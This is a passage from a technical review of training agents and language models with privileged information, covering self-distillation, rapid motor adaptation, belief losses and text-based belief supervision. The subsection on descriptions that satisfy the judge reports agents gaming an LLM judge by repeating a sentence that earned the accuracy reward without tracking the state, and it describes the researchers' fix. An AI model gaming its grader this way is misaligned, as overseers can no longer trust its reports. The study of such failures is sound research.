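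*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this loss splits the same way as the tiger student's. The best possible student matches the teacher averaged over the reference solutions the teacher might have received. Its remaining loss is the mutual information between the next token and the reference.

They tested this on an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The divergence between teacher and student fell for a few steps and then returned to about its original level, whereas it kept falling with a separate, larger teacher that received the same input as the student. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. The model also increasingly referred to a reference solution that it didn't have. In one answer, it rejected its own calculation because "the reference solution" gave a different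 result.

Averaging alone could produce some of this. The teacher may mention having a solution whichever one it receives, so averaging over solutions keeps the mention while removing the solution's content. Yang and colleagues emphasise another cause, a component of each example's gradient that is specific to that example's reference and doesn't shrink as training goes on. This component averages to zero over all possible references, but they argue that its effects accumulate and lead the model to memorise links between particular questions and solutions.

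The theorem proves that the remaining loss exists, but not that it causes the decline. Training a belief on sampled state labels also produces gradient noise that cancels only on average, and that noise isn't harmful in itself. One difference may be that a simulator can keep producing new episodes, whereas a model can memorise a set of problems that each have one written solution.

In RLSD, the remedy Yang and colleagues propose, the reward determines whether an attempt's tokens become more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusts the size of each change by up to 20%. The teacher's influence fades to zero over the first 50 steps. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 51.5% for the original model to 56.2% with RLSD, compared with 53.9% for reward alone and 52.5% for self-distillation.

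### Teachers that never show how to look

The closest parallel to the tiger example comes from models that answer questions about small details in large images. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen et al., 2026) studies a form of self-distillation in which the teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image. In a typical case, that part made up 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's.

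The original model used its zoom tool on every question. Students from four published methods used it on 7% to 59% of questions, and they answered "yes" to false claims about the image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. The teacher already has the crop, so it answers confidently and never zooms, just as the tiger teacher never listens. Dai and colleagues note that reweighting the teacher's labels cannot supply an action the teacher never takes.

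In this case, however, the student can obtain the same information as the teacher, because the crop comes from the student's own image. Dai and colleagues' method, LEAP, trains the model separately on when to zoom, where to zoom and what to answer. The model learns when to zoom from the questions it fails to answer without zooming, and where to zoom from how well its chosen region overlaps with the teacher's crop. The four-billion-parameter model trained this way used the zoom tool on 87% of questions and made fewer false affirmations than students of the earlier methods. It scored an average of 5.5 points higher on six tests than Vision-OPD, the basic version of the crop-teacher method.

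Vision-OPD scored 76.8, against 71.7 for reward training on the same data. Copying the privileged teacher still produced a useful student, although it discouraged zooming and made the student overconfident.

### How general is the failure?

Self-distillation doesn't always end in collapse. The table compares self-distillation and reward training as gains in percentage points over the same starting model.

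| Study | Test | Self-distillation | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Five tests of reasoning about images | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Three mathematics competitions | +4.2 | +1.9 |
| Penaloza and colleagues, with reward added | TravelPlanner | +13.9 | +3.9 |
| Penaloza and colleagues, with reward added | τ-Bench retail | +24.0 | +20.6 |

The mathematics result comes from *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026), but the paper also proves that a teacher can succeed every time and teach its student nothing. Suppose a response consists of ten symbols, each 0 or 1, and is correct only if all ten are the same. A student that picks symbols at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. A teacher that sees the student's finished response and repeats its last symbol in every position always succeeds. But the last symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so averaged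 over the student's responses, the teacher gives both symbols equal probability at every position. The student already does this, so copying the teacher changes nothing.

Their own method also shows the teacher the student's whole attempt. It trains the teacher to leave the student's behaviour unchanged when the attempt was correct, and otherwise to move towards a correct answer while staying close to the student's behaviour. This raised the gain in mathematics from 4.2 points to 9.8.

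*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) measures where the teacher's advantage lies. The experimenters cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts at mathematics problems partway through, then let the model continue with or without the reference solution. On attempts that had originally failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The reference helps mostly on failed attempts, which are also where the student is least able to imitate the teacher. About 70% of the attempts used in training never reached a correct answer, mostly because they ran out of space.

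The gain from self-distillation in their experiments shrank from 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.98 at four billion and 0.14 at eight billion. When they trained only on attempts whose final answer was correct, the gain stayed between 3.2 and 3.8 points at all three sizes. This requires sampling 512 attempts per training step instead of 32.

Later measurements also found harm that average scores can hide. Robert and Qader's review describes an experiment in which self-distillation raised an eight-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had lost some of its less common ways of reaching an answer. The review also reports a study by Kaur and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 17%, in relative terms, for models that reason at length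 before answering. Kaur and colleagues' explanation resembles the tiger example, where the teacher never listens. A teacher that has the answer doesn't need to hesitate or double-check, so it makes words such as "wait" and "maybe" less likely, and the student loses a habit that helps it find answers by itself.

Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it, and that hints and plans tend to transfer better than final answers. They also warn that scores on these tests are unreliable. One widely used competition has only 30 questions, and the same model's score can change by as much as 15 points between runs, so small differences between methods on such tests mean little. Most of the studies also used small models from a single family.

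The strongest challenge to the leakage account is that much of the benefit doesn't come from the privileged information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on short, direct answers, using the same model set to reason first as the teacher. They then tested the student with reasoning switched on. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, 2.4 when it had the right answer, and 3.1 when it had a polished solution. The extra gain from the polished solution was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six kinds of reference. In a second model, the full reasoning behind the solution added a clearer two points at step 50, but by step 100 every version was less accurate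 than the original model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanation about hesitation. Privileged teachers made words of reconsideration less likely both when training helped and when it hurt, and relaxing the loss on those words barely changed how often the student used them. With the same teacher and references, training had improved the student at step 50 when it practiced with short answers, but made it worse when it practiced with long reasoning. Because the long attempts also had the loss applied only to their opening part, the experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from the reasoning, the length or the partial coverage.

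## Can an agent come to depend on inputs that vanish at deployment?

Yes, and the risk is greatest when the policy itself receives the true state in training. The students in the previous section never did, but some designers skip the copying step and train a single policy that takes the state, or a compressed encoding of it, as an input. At deployment, they feed the same policy an estimate computed from the history. Errors in the estimate then cause errors in behaviour, and the policy has not been trained to handle them.

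An agent trained with a belief loss alone is safer, because its policy takes the same kind of input, a history, before and after deployment. It can still depend on the policy that produced its training data and on how often things happen in the simulator.

### A policy that has only received correct inputs

Suppose a designer trains a policy for the tiger game with one input, which is 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The policy learns to open the safe door at once. At deployment, an estimator computes the input from the growls, and at the start of a game the correct estimate is 0.5. Training never determined what the policy does at 0.5, and the policy never needed to listen. Even a perfect estimator doesn't fix this, because after one growl from the left it outputs 0.85, and a policy that treats this as nearly 1 opens the right door and loses 6.5 on average. The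 policy is in effect its own privileged teacher and has the same imitation gap.

Small errors can matter too. RAIL, the method from the previous section, uses a loss that makes the teacher's and student's encodings nearly identical. When Mammadov and colleagues trained it without that loss, the policy succeeded in TunnelVision 96% of the time with the teacher's encodings and 66% with the student's.

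The estimator has the same weakness as a student trained by behaviour cloning if it trains only on episodes in which the policy received the true state. Its training data then leaves out the situations that its own errors lead to, so one wrong estimate makes the next more likely to be wrong.

### Rapid motor adaptation

The best-known example of this design is rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RMA* for a four-legged robot without cameras. The privileged state consisted of 17 numbers describing the load on the robot, the strength of its motors, the friction of the ground and the local height of the terrain. Training had two phases:

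1. An encoder compressed the 17 numbers into eight. The policy received these eight numbers, the robot's joint readings and its previous action. Reward trained the encoder and the policy together over 1.2 billion simulated steps.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 steps of readings and actions, using squared error. This is possible because a leg responds differently to the same command on a slippery floor or under a heavy load.

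Kumar and colleagues anticipated the estimator's problem. In the second phase, the robot walked using estimates from the initially untrained module, while the simulator recorded the true encoding at every step. The module therefore learned from stumbles as well as good walking. Later methods have kept this step. In *PTLD* (2026), which trains robot hands, the policy that will be deployed collects the data and the privileged encoder supplies the labels.

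The table shows success rates in simulation, averaged over three trained policies with 1,000 episodes each.

| What the policy used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The true encoding | 76.2% |
| The encoding estimated by the adaptation module | 73.5% |
| No encoding, in training or in the test | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the physical quantities instead of the encoding | 56.5% |
| The true encoding in training, but no adaptation module in the test | 52.1% |

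Performance fell by only 2.7 points between the two phases, but the last row shows that the policy had come to depend on its extra input. Without the adaptation module, it did ten points worse than a policy that had never received an encoding.

The test was harder than training, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 and conditions that changed every 100 steps on average instead of every 250. The module's 50-step window therefore contained a change about 40% of the time, compared with 18% in training. Turning off the module also hurt the real robot, which then could not move forward with more than 8 kg on its back, but with the module carried up to 12 kg, its own weight.

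The policy gets no practice with imperfect estimates in the second phase, and this hurt performance on a less stable robot. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied RMA to the two-legged robot Cassie. The estimator's error never became small, probably because the robot's history didn't reveal everything in the encoding. In simulation, the average return was 340.0 with privileged information and 273.6 with estimates. The average time before a fall dropped from 14.2 to 11.4 seconds.

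To fix this, they added a third phase, in which they froze the adaptation module and continued to train the policy on reward, with the estimates as its input. The return rose to 335.8 and the time before a fall to 14.0 seconds. The policy recovered over 90% of the lost return with no new information, since the estimator had not changed. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the policy's lack of practice with imperfect inputs. The evidence is thin, because each figure averages ten episodes and the third phase also gave the policy more training. *HEFT* (2026), which trains a full-size humanoid to carry heavy loads, includes the same kind of phase.

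In the tiger game, a third phase would let the policy learn to listen, because its input would then start each game at 0.5 and change with every growl.

### Penalising what the estimator cannot predict

In RMA, nothing stops the encoder from including facts that the robot's history doesn't reveal. Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022), in *Deep Whole-Body Control*, address this with regularised online adaptation, which trains the encoder, the policy and the estimator together on the loss

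−J + λ ‖z − sg[ẑ]‖ + ‖sg[z] − ẑ‖

Here J is the expected reward, z is the encoding of the true state, ẑ is the estimate from the history, and sg is the stop-gradient described earlier. The last term trains the estimator to match the encoding, as in RMA. The middle term trains the encoder to produce encodings that the estimator can predict. If the encoder adds a fact that the history doesn't reveal, the gap between z and ẑ widens and the penalty grows. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. RMA is the special case in which λ stays at 0 and the estimator starts learning only after the policy has finished.

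Fu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. They loaded the robot's body with 5 to 6 kg, compared with at most 3 kg in training.

| Measure | RMA | Regularised online adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between true and estimated encodings | 0.31 | 0.0002 |
| Survival rate | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| Error in the position and angle of the arm's gripper | 0.26 | 0.21 |

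Training with the penalty only slightly lowered the privileged policy's survival rate with the true encoding, from 98.3% to 97.8%.

A small distance between the encodings proves little by itself, because an encoder that always output the same numbers would be perfectly predictable but useless. The reward term discourages this. A policy trained without any encoding had a gripper error of 0.40, nearly twice that of the new method, which suggests that the predictable encoding still contained useful information. RAIL instead enforces the same restriction by preventing reward from changing the encoder.

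### Using the state to control noise

Another approach never passes the state to the policy as an ordinary input. In *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning* (Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2020), the state only decides how much noise to add to the agent's features. One network turns the observation x into features h(x), and a second network turns the privileged state s into a noise level v(s) for each feature. The rest of the agent receives

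h(x) × ε, where ε is drawn from a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and v(s)

A term in the loss, with weight β, rewards high noise levels, which pushes the second network to keep the noise low only for features that matter in the current state. The agent learns to rely on those features.

At execution, the designers delete the second network and set the noise to zero, so ε is always 1. This is also the median of ε in training, so the clean features are close to those the agent trained on.

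Kamienny and colleagues tested the method in a grid world of three connected rooms. The agent saw a 5 × 5 area around itself and had 100 steps to reach a goal, with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They compared it with five other agents, using five random seeds:

- a recurrent agent trained on reward alone;
- the same agent with an extra loss for reconstructing the full state;
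- a student that copied a privileged teacher;
- an agent with the same two networks but a hand-set noise schedule;
- an agent whose noise depended on the observation instead of the state.

The new agent had the highest return of the six and came closest to an agent that could always see the full state. It was the only one that reliably reached the goal from every starting position, while the others failed from the room farthest from the goal. The agent whose noise depended on the observation did no better than the plain recurrent agent, so the gain came from the privileged state and not from noise in general. The method worked equally well, and learned faster, when the privileged information was a picture of the current room with the correct exit marked. With the full state, its results depended heavily on β.

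The method didn't improve the agent's belief about its own position. A linear probe of the agent's memory identified the position 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the plain agent and 94.8% for the agent trained to reconstruct the state.

A further test suggests that some dependence remained. While the noise network was on, the probe always placed the agent in the correct room, although it was less certain of the exact cell. With the network removed, the probe sometimes chose the wrong room. The noise pattern probably carried information about the room into the agent's memory, and that information was missing at execution. The loss did little harm in this small environment, the only one the researchers tried.

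### What a belief loss can still carry over

An agent with a belief loss has no input to lose, but its belief reflects the episodes on which it was trained.

Suppose an agent learns the tiger game with the usual rewards and stops listening once one side leads by two growls, so its training data contains no game with a lead of three. If the penalty for meeting the tiger later rises from 100 to 1,000, opening a door at a lead of two loses about 20 on average. The agent now has to wait for longer leads, which its belief network has never trained on. Wang and colleagues kept updating Believer's belief model on fresh episodes for a similar reason, but that is possible only while labels are available.

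The problem is worse when the environment includes other agents, because a change in their behaviour changes the meaning of what the agent observes. *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* (Sokota, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players have to infer their own cards from what the others do, so the correct belief depends on the others' strategies.

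The researchers first trained a belief network on games between fixed policies. In the test, some players searched before each move to improve their policies, so they no longer played as they had in the training data. To correct the belief during the game, the researchers drew possible states from the current belief, simulated one step with the policies now in use, and trained the network on the results for 10,000 gradient steps before the next move. The table shows the average log loss per card.

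| Players who searched | Original belief network | With correction during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| One | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| Both | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The correction helped even when neither player searched, probably because the network could focus on the situations about to arise. It helped about twice as much when both players searched, as expected if the original belief had become outdated. The network's inputs differ between rows, so only the differences within each row are meaningful. The correction also needs a simulator and heavy computation at every move, which is impractical for most deployed agents.

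The agent can also make errors because the simulator's frequencies differ from those at deployment. In the earlier example of the building, the tiger is on the left 80% of the time. After two more growls from the right than from the left, the agent puts the probability that the tiger is on the right at 0.97, but the correct probability is 0.89. It opens the left door expecting to gain 6.7, but loses 2.2 on average.

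Its average return, however, stays at about 4 per game. The agent chooses the safe door 97% of the time whichever side the tiger is on, so how often the tiger is on each side doesn't affect its score. A designer who checked only the return would not notice that the agent's stated beliefs are misleading.

### Tests that expose dependence

The simplest test is to run the same policy with the true state and then with its estimate. Part of the difference in return is the value of the information itself. In the tiger game, an agent that sees the tiger earns 10 and a good agent that has to listen earns about 4, so a gap of 6 would not mean that the second agent was badly trained. The experiment on Cassie suggests a better measure, which is how much the return rises when the policy continues training on the estimates while the estimator stays fixed, because that gain is the part of the loss that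 more training can remove.

It also helps to include a policy that never had the privileged input, as the RMA experiments did. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind for a robot hand turning a screwdriver. The policy that received privileged information did best, which shows why designers accept the risk of dependence. A policy trained with only a privileged critic, and so with no input to lose at deployment, did noticeably worse, and one trained without any privileged information did worse still. A policy that used a history of joint readings came close to the best one, so the dependence could mostly be overcome in this task.

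The second test is to shift the environment. RMA and regularised online adaptation both passed it for loads outside the training range. The tiger example shows that the test should measure the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as well as its return. In Xiao's experiment with noisy readings, both measures got worse as the noise increased, and privileged targets didn't help.

The third test is to remove a privileged signal while there is still time to train. Designers who move from a simulator to a real robot have to do this anyway. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding robot contest, removed every part of the model that depended on facts available only in the simulator, such as distances between points on the garment. It also dropped a step in which the simulated policy generated several possible actions and chose the best, because the network that scored them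 had learned from those facts.

An agent can need a signal to discover a strategy but hardly need it to carry the strategy out. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained an agent to control the drag on a cylinder in a tank of flowing water by rotating the cylinder. With live measurements of the flow behind the cylinder, the agent learned to increase the drag by 25.5%. Without them, it did not learn to do so in any of ten training runs, and the average increase was 1.8%. When the researchers recorded the successful agent's movements and replayed them with no observations at all, the drag still rose by 23.2%.

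Terpin and D'Andrea caution that they replayed the movements under closely matched conditions, so feedback may still matter when conditions vary. The result also depends on the task, since one good sequence of movements works every time in this task. In the tiger game, by contrast, replaying the actions from a successful game would open the tiger's door half the time.

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of withdrawing privileged inputs. The agents were language models that wrote and repeatedly revised programs to control simulated robot arms. In one condition, the programs had the exact positions and shapes of objects for the first half of the revisions and only camera and depth data for the second half. In the other, they had only camera and depth data throughout. The table shows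 success rates on new layouts, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Exact state first | Camera and depth data only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hanging | 16% | 63% |
| Gear meshing | 33% | 40% |
| USB-C insertion | 31% | 16% |
| Kitchen | 33% | 62% |
| Coffee | 76% | 64% |
| Threading | 86% | 2% |
| Mug cleanup | 93% | 77% |
| Average | 52% | 46% |

The average favours starting with the exact state, but only because of threading. Without that task, the averages are 47% and 54%.

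The two worst results have different causes. In the kitchen task, the early programs settled on a grasp that needed more precision than the cameras could provide, which is a clear case of dependence on the exact state. In tool hanging, success was below 10% even while the programs had the exact state, so the problem began before the state was removed. A designer can tell these cases apart only by measuring success before and after removing the state.

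Agents did not always recover, even when they had time to do so after the switch. They mostly patched the programs they had. The average program grew from 12.0 to 12.7 routines, while programs written with camera and depth data alone ended with 16.1. Chen and colleagues found that programs written with the exact state usually did less checking and had fewer ways to recover from errors. They removed all the exact information at once, so the experiment doesn't show which facts the programs had relied on. Removing one signal at a time would show that, but it would require a separate training run for each.

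## How are beliefs supervised in agents built on language models?

Some designers of language-model agents have the model write its belief as text and reward the text for matching the simulator's state, while others keep the belief in hidden vectors and train it with a belief loss. Text is easier to read than hidden vectors, but a reward guides training less precisely than a loss does. Where researchers have separated the effects, supervision with the simulator's state raised the success rate by a few points, less than other parts of the design did.

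### Rewarding text and training vectors

When an agent writes its beliefs as text, a judge, usually another language model, scores the text by comparing it with the simulator's state. Backpropagation cannot pass through the agent's choice of tokens or the judge's score, so designers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring text more likely. Because the score covers a whole passage, it takes many attempts to learn which words affected it. A loss on hidden vectors instead gives a separate correction for each fact the belief gets wrong.

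The type of score also matters. Suppose an agent in the tiger game writes where it thinks the tiger is and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. After one growl from the left, writing "left" every time earns 0.85 on average, while writing "left" 85% of the time and "right" 15% of the time earns only 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The reward therefore trains the agent to name only the most probable state, which is not enough to choose the right action. To teach it a belief, a designer would need to have the agent write a probability and grade it with a proper score, such as the log loss.

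### Describing the present and predicting the next step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open-weight model with three billion parameters that reads images and text, on five tasks:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box onto a target;
- FrozenLake, in which it crosses a grid without falling into a hole;
- Navigation, in which it looks for an object in a simulated home, using first-person images;
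- PrimitiveSkill, in which it controls a robot arm;
- SVG Reconstruction, in which it writes drawing code to reproduce an image.

At every turn, the model describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and then acts. The researchers first rewarded the model only for succeeding and for using this format, without checking whether its descriptions were true. Averaged over the five tasks, a model trained to act without reasoning scored 0.28, one that reasoned freely scored 0.67, and one that described both the current and next states scored 0.76. Describing only the current state gave 0.56, and describing only the next state gave 0.68.

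They then added a reward for accuracy. They convert the simulator's state into a few sentences, for example that the box is above the player and in the same column, and a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, checks the agent's text against them. Each turn, a correct description earns 0.5 and a correct prediction another 0.5. A game of Sokoban lasts at most three turns, so accurate text can earn up to 3, compared with 10 for solving the puzzle.

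At the same time, Wang and colleagues changed how training assigns credit. The original algorithm added up all the rewards and attached the total to the last token of the episode, which hid the difference between turns with correct descriptions and turns with wrong ones. The new one first estimates how well each turn went, then distributes that estimate over the turn's tokens. The table compares the agent before and after both changes.

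| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| PrimitiveSkill | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SVG Reconstruction | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Sokoban accounts for three fifths of the total gain. SVG Reconstruction has no changing world to describe, so its agent received only the new credit assignment.

The researchers also trained agents with one change at a time, but reported the results as training curves, not test scores. The accuracy reward alone consistently improved on the original agent. The new credit assignment alone gave large gains on some tasks but made training unstable on others. Combining the two gave the most stable training. These results support the accuracy reward but don't show how much of the 0.06 it contributed.

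In another test, adding the new credit assignment to an agent that reasoned freely left its success on Sokoban at 0.43, so the gain on that task probably needed the accuracy reward. But the freely reasoning agent scored 0.57 in the main comparison, so results on this task seem to vary a lot between experiments. The gain also varied between models. Both changes together raised success on Sokoban from 0.63 to 0.92 for a larger version of the same model, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 for InternVL3-2B, a model from another family.

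Little is hidden from the agent in these tasks. The images in Sokoban and FrozenLake show the whole grid, so the labels mostly teach the model to read a picture, as the enemy labels did in Doom. In Navigation, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and the score rose by 0.02.

The best format for a belief depended on the task. On Sokoban, agents that described the state in ordinary sentences scored 0.61, while those that wrote lists of coordinates scored 0.28, probably because the model could not read exact positions from the image. On the robot arm task, where the prompt already listed the objects' coordinates, the two formats did about equally well.

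### Descriptions that satisfy the judge

Some agents learned to earn the accuracy reward without tracking the state. In FrozenLake, where a picture of a gift marks the goal, an agent late in training wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" in very different situations. The judge was instructed to count a prediction as correct whenever the player ended up on the goal, so this sentence earned the reward on every winning move, and the agent did not need to work out where it was or where the holes were.

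Wang and colleagues saw this more often with the new credit assignment, which made the agent better at finding whatever the judge would accept. They also found that the agents' wording became short and formulaic during training with or without an accuracy reward, so repetitive text alone is not a sign of cheating.

Their remedy has two parts. In the first, a language model converts the agent's description into a structured list of facts, and a program compares this list with the simulator's. The program uses the F1 score, which falls both when the agent states something false and when it leaves something out. If the true state contains three spatial relations and the agent correctly states only one, the F1 score is 0.5. The yes-or-no judge for Sokoban, whose instructions asked for at least one relation, could have accepted the same description. The second part is a penalty of 0.1 for a sentence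 that is among the agent's most frequent and also scores below 0.7, so repeating a correct sentence is not penalized.

### Claims with confidence labels

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has the agent state how sure it is of its beliefs. The agent consists of two language models that learn together. The belief model reads the goal, its previous belief and the new observation, then writes a list of short claims, such as that the east exit probably leads to the hallway. Each claim has one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". The policy model chooses an action from the goal, this list and the current observation, without the rest of the history.

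The policy model's only reward is for winning the game. The belief model's reward is zero if the text breaks the required format, and otherwise it is the average of four scores:

- **tracking**, for adding what the observation revealed and dropping what it contradicted;
- **correctness**, for claims that match the game's true state;
- **diversity**, for spreading the claims evenly over the seven labels;
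- **success**, for winning the game.

A larger language model scores tracking and correctness. To score tracking, it receives the old belief, the observation and the new belief, but no privileged state. To score correctness, it receives the true state and the claims, but not the agent's history, so it can check whether a claim is true but cannot judge how confident the agent had reason to be.

The correctness score is a poor guide to calibration. A true claim gets full credit, or half if the judge considers its label badly wrong, and a false claim gets none. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that the key is in the chest. If the agent writes "confirmed" and the judge accepts the label, it scores 0.6 on average. If it writes "possible", it averages 0.6, or 0.3 if the judge halves the credit. Hedging therefore cannot raise the score here. The diversity score encourages hedging, but it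 does so regardless of the evidence.

The labels were too cautious. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, but claims marked "unknown" were also true 54% to 68% of the time. Singh and colleagues' analysis overstates the problem by treating "unknown" as a probability of zero, when it normally means the agent has no idea. The average squared gap between the labels' probabilities and the truth fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14, which they describe as progressive calibration. However, an agent that gave every claim a probability of 50% would do better, scoring 0.25. The gap may also have shrunk only because the agent had seen more of the game, since the share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%.

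Singh and colleagues trained the agent on Quest, a text adventure with rooms, keys and containers, and also tested it on two other games. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the agent won 79.3% of games on average, compared with 74.0% for a model trained with reinforcement learning to act on the full history. With a three-billion-parameter base model, the win rates were 72.8% and 58.3%. The next table shows how the Qwen3-4B agent performed when the belief model received fewer kinds of reward.

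| Rewards for the belief model | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| All except tracking and correctness | 72.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Success only | 59.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% | 60.8% |

The format and diversity rewards, which need neither a judge nor the true state, account for 14.5 of the 18.5 points between the last row and the first. The two judged rewards account for the other four. They raised success on Quest and Treasure but lowered it by 13 points on Cooking. With the smaller base model, training the belief model on success alone lowered the average by only 1.5 points. Singh and colleagues did not remove the correctness reward by itself, so their experiments do not show how much access to the true state contributed. Freezing the belief model and training only the policy lowered the average much more, to 56.7%.

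### Competing hypotheses in hidden vectors

*LAMB* stores the agent's belief as vectors and trains them with a loss. One shared vector is meant to hold what the agent has established, and eight others hold competing hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a weight. If the agent is looking for a laptop and has found the dresser empty, the shared vector can store that fact once, while the hypotheses place the laptop on the bed, in a drawer or on a shelf.

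After each action, every hypothesis predicts the outcome before the belief changes. Hypotheses that predicted the real outcome better than average receive a positive score, and the others a negative one. The agent uses these scores, the action and the new observation to revise the hypotheses' vectors, and a small network then computes new weights. This resembles Bayes' rule, but the network learns how far to move the weights instead of calculating it. The agent then converts the belief into 12 vectors and places them before the current observation in the input to the policy, an adapted version of Qwen3-8B, so the input stays about the same length however long the episode lasts.

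Training minimises

L = L_act + 0.2 (L_state + L_out) + 0.1 L_com

Here L_act trains the agent to copy expert actions, L_state is the belief loss on up to six simulator facts per step, L_out scores predictions of each action's outcome, and L_com trains the shared vector to distinguish real observations from altered ones. A stop-gradient keeps the copying loss from changing the hypothesis weights, so that they represent how likely each hypothesis is rather than what helps the policy copy the expert. Training backpropagates errors through only one environment step, so having a target at every step matters more. The agent has no simulator facts at execution.

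The main test used 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home in which the agent has to find objects, heat or clean them, and put them away. The agent's designers also retrained it with parts removed.

| Version | Success within 30 steps | Success within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| No loss on simulator facts | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| No loss on action outcomes | 88.5% | 94.0% |
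| No competing hypotheses | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| No shared vector | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Policy does not receive the belief | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| 12 unstructured vectors, same extra losses | 46.5% | 51.5% |

Without the simulator facts, success within 30 steps fell by 6 points (12 of 200 tasks), about twice the typical chance difference between two tests of this size. Success within 50 steps fell by 3.5 points (7 tasks), which could easily be chance. The agent also averaged 13.9 steps per task with the facts and 16.7 without them.

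The architecture mattered much more than the labels. With the same extra losses but no separation into shared and competing parts, success within 30 steps fell by 46 points. That drop may overstate the architecture's benefit. The agent with unstructured vectors did far worse than the agent with no belief, so its vectors must have hurt the policy's performance, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The agent with no belief succeeded 80% of the time, which shows that most of these tasks need little memory. The full belief added 12.5 points, and removing the simulator facts lost about half of that gain.

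In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the full agent completed 83.5% of tasks, compared with 61.5% for the best other agent trained for the benchmark. The tests do not show whether the weights are calibrated.

### Text beliefs without state labels

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains a text belief without using the simulator's state. The belief contains the task, a short description of the current stage, the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available, and any observations the model chose to save. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is not a probability distribution over states. It can record that a drawer was empty, but it does not give a probability for each remaining place.

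The labels come from recordings of successful episodes. A language model reads each recording, identifies the actions the agent needed to succeed, describes the stages, and marks the observations that later proved necessary. This process requires no hidden facts about the environment, but the model has access to how each episode ended, so the labels still contain privileged information in the form of hindsight.

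Hindsight also changes the actions that the model learns. If the recorded agent looked in an empty drawer before finding a mug in the cabinet, the training label for the earlier moment becomes the action that led to the cabinet. The agent's belief at that moment gave it no reason to prefer the cabinet, so this is another case of the imitation gap. It does little harm when a wrong guess wastes only a step or two and the belief records the attempt. In the tiger game, however, the agent in a successful recording would still win if its listening steps were removed, so listening would not count as essential and would never be a training label.

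Across eight environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method trained on the same recordings. In an ablation on ALFWorld with a one-billion-parameter model, better action labels accounted for 36 of the 41.5 points gained. A model that read its full history and copied the recorded actions succeeded 48.5% of the time. Training only on the useful actions raised this to 80.5%, and replacing the others with hindsight labels raised it to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to the compact belief then raised it to 90.0% and halved the amount of text the model read.

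It is hard to tell from these studies whether state labels beat hindsight labels. In Singh and colleagues' tests on text adventures with Qwen3-4B, PABU won 62.7% of games and their own agent, Agent-BRACE, won 79.3%. PABU did worst on Cooking, which they attribute to its assumption of steady progress towards the goal. The order reversed in *LAMB*'s comparison on ALFWorld, where PABU succeeded 86.5% of the time within 30 steps and Agent-BRACE 30.5%. LAMB without its simulator facts also scored 86.5%. PABU learns from successful recordings, while Agent-BRACE learns mainly from its own attempts, so the rankings reflect the tasks and the training data as much as the labels.

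### Does an accurate belief improve decisions?

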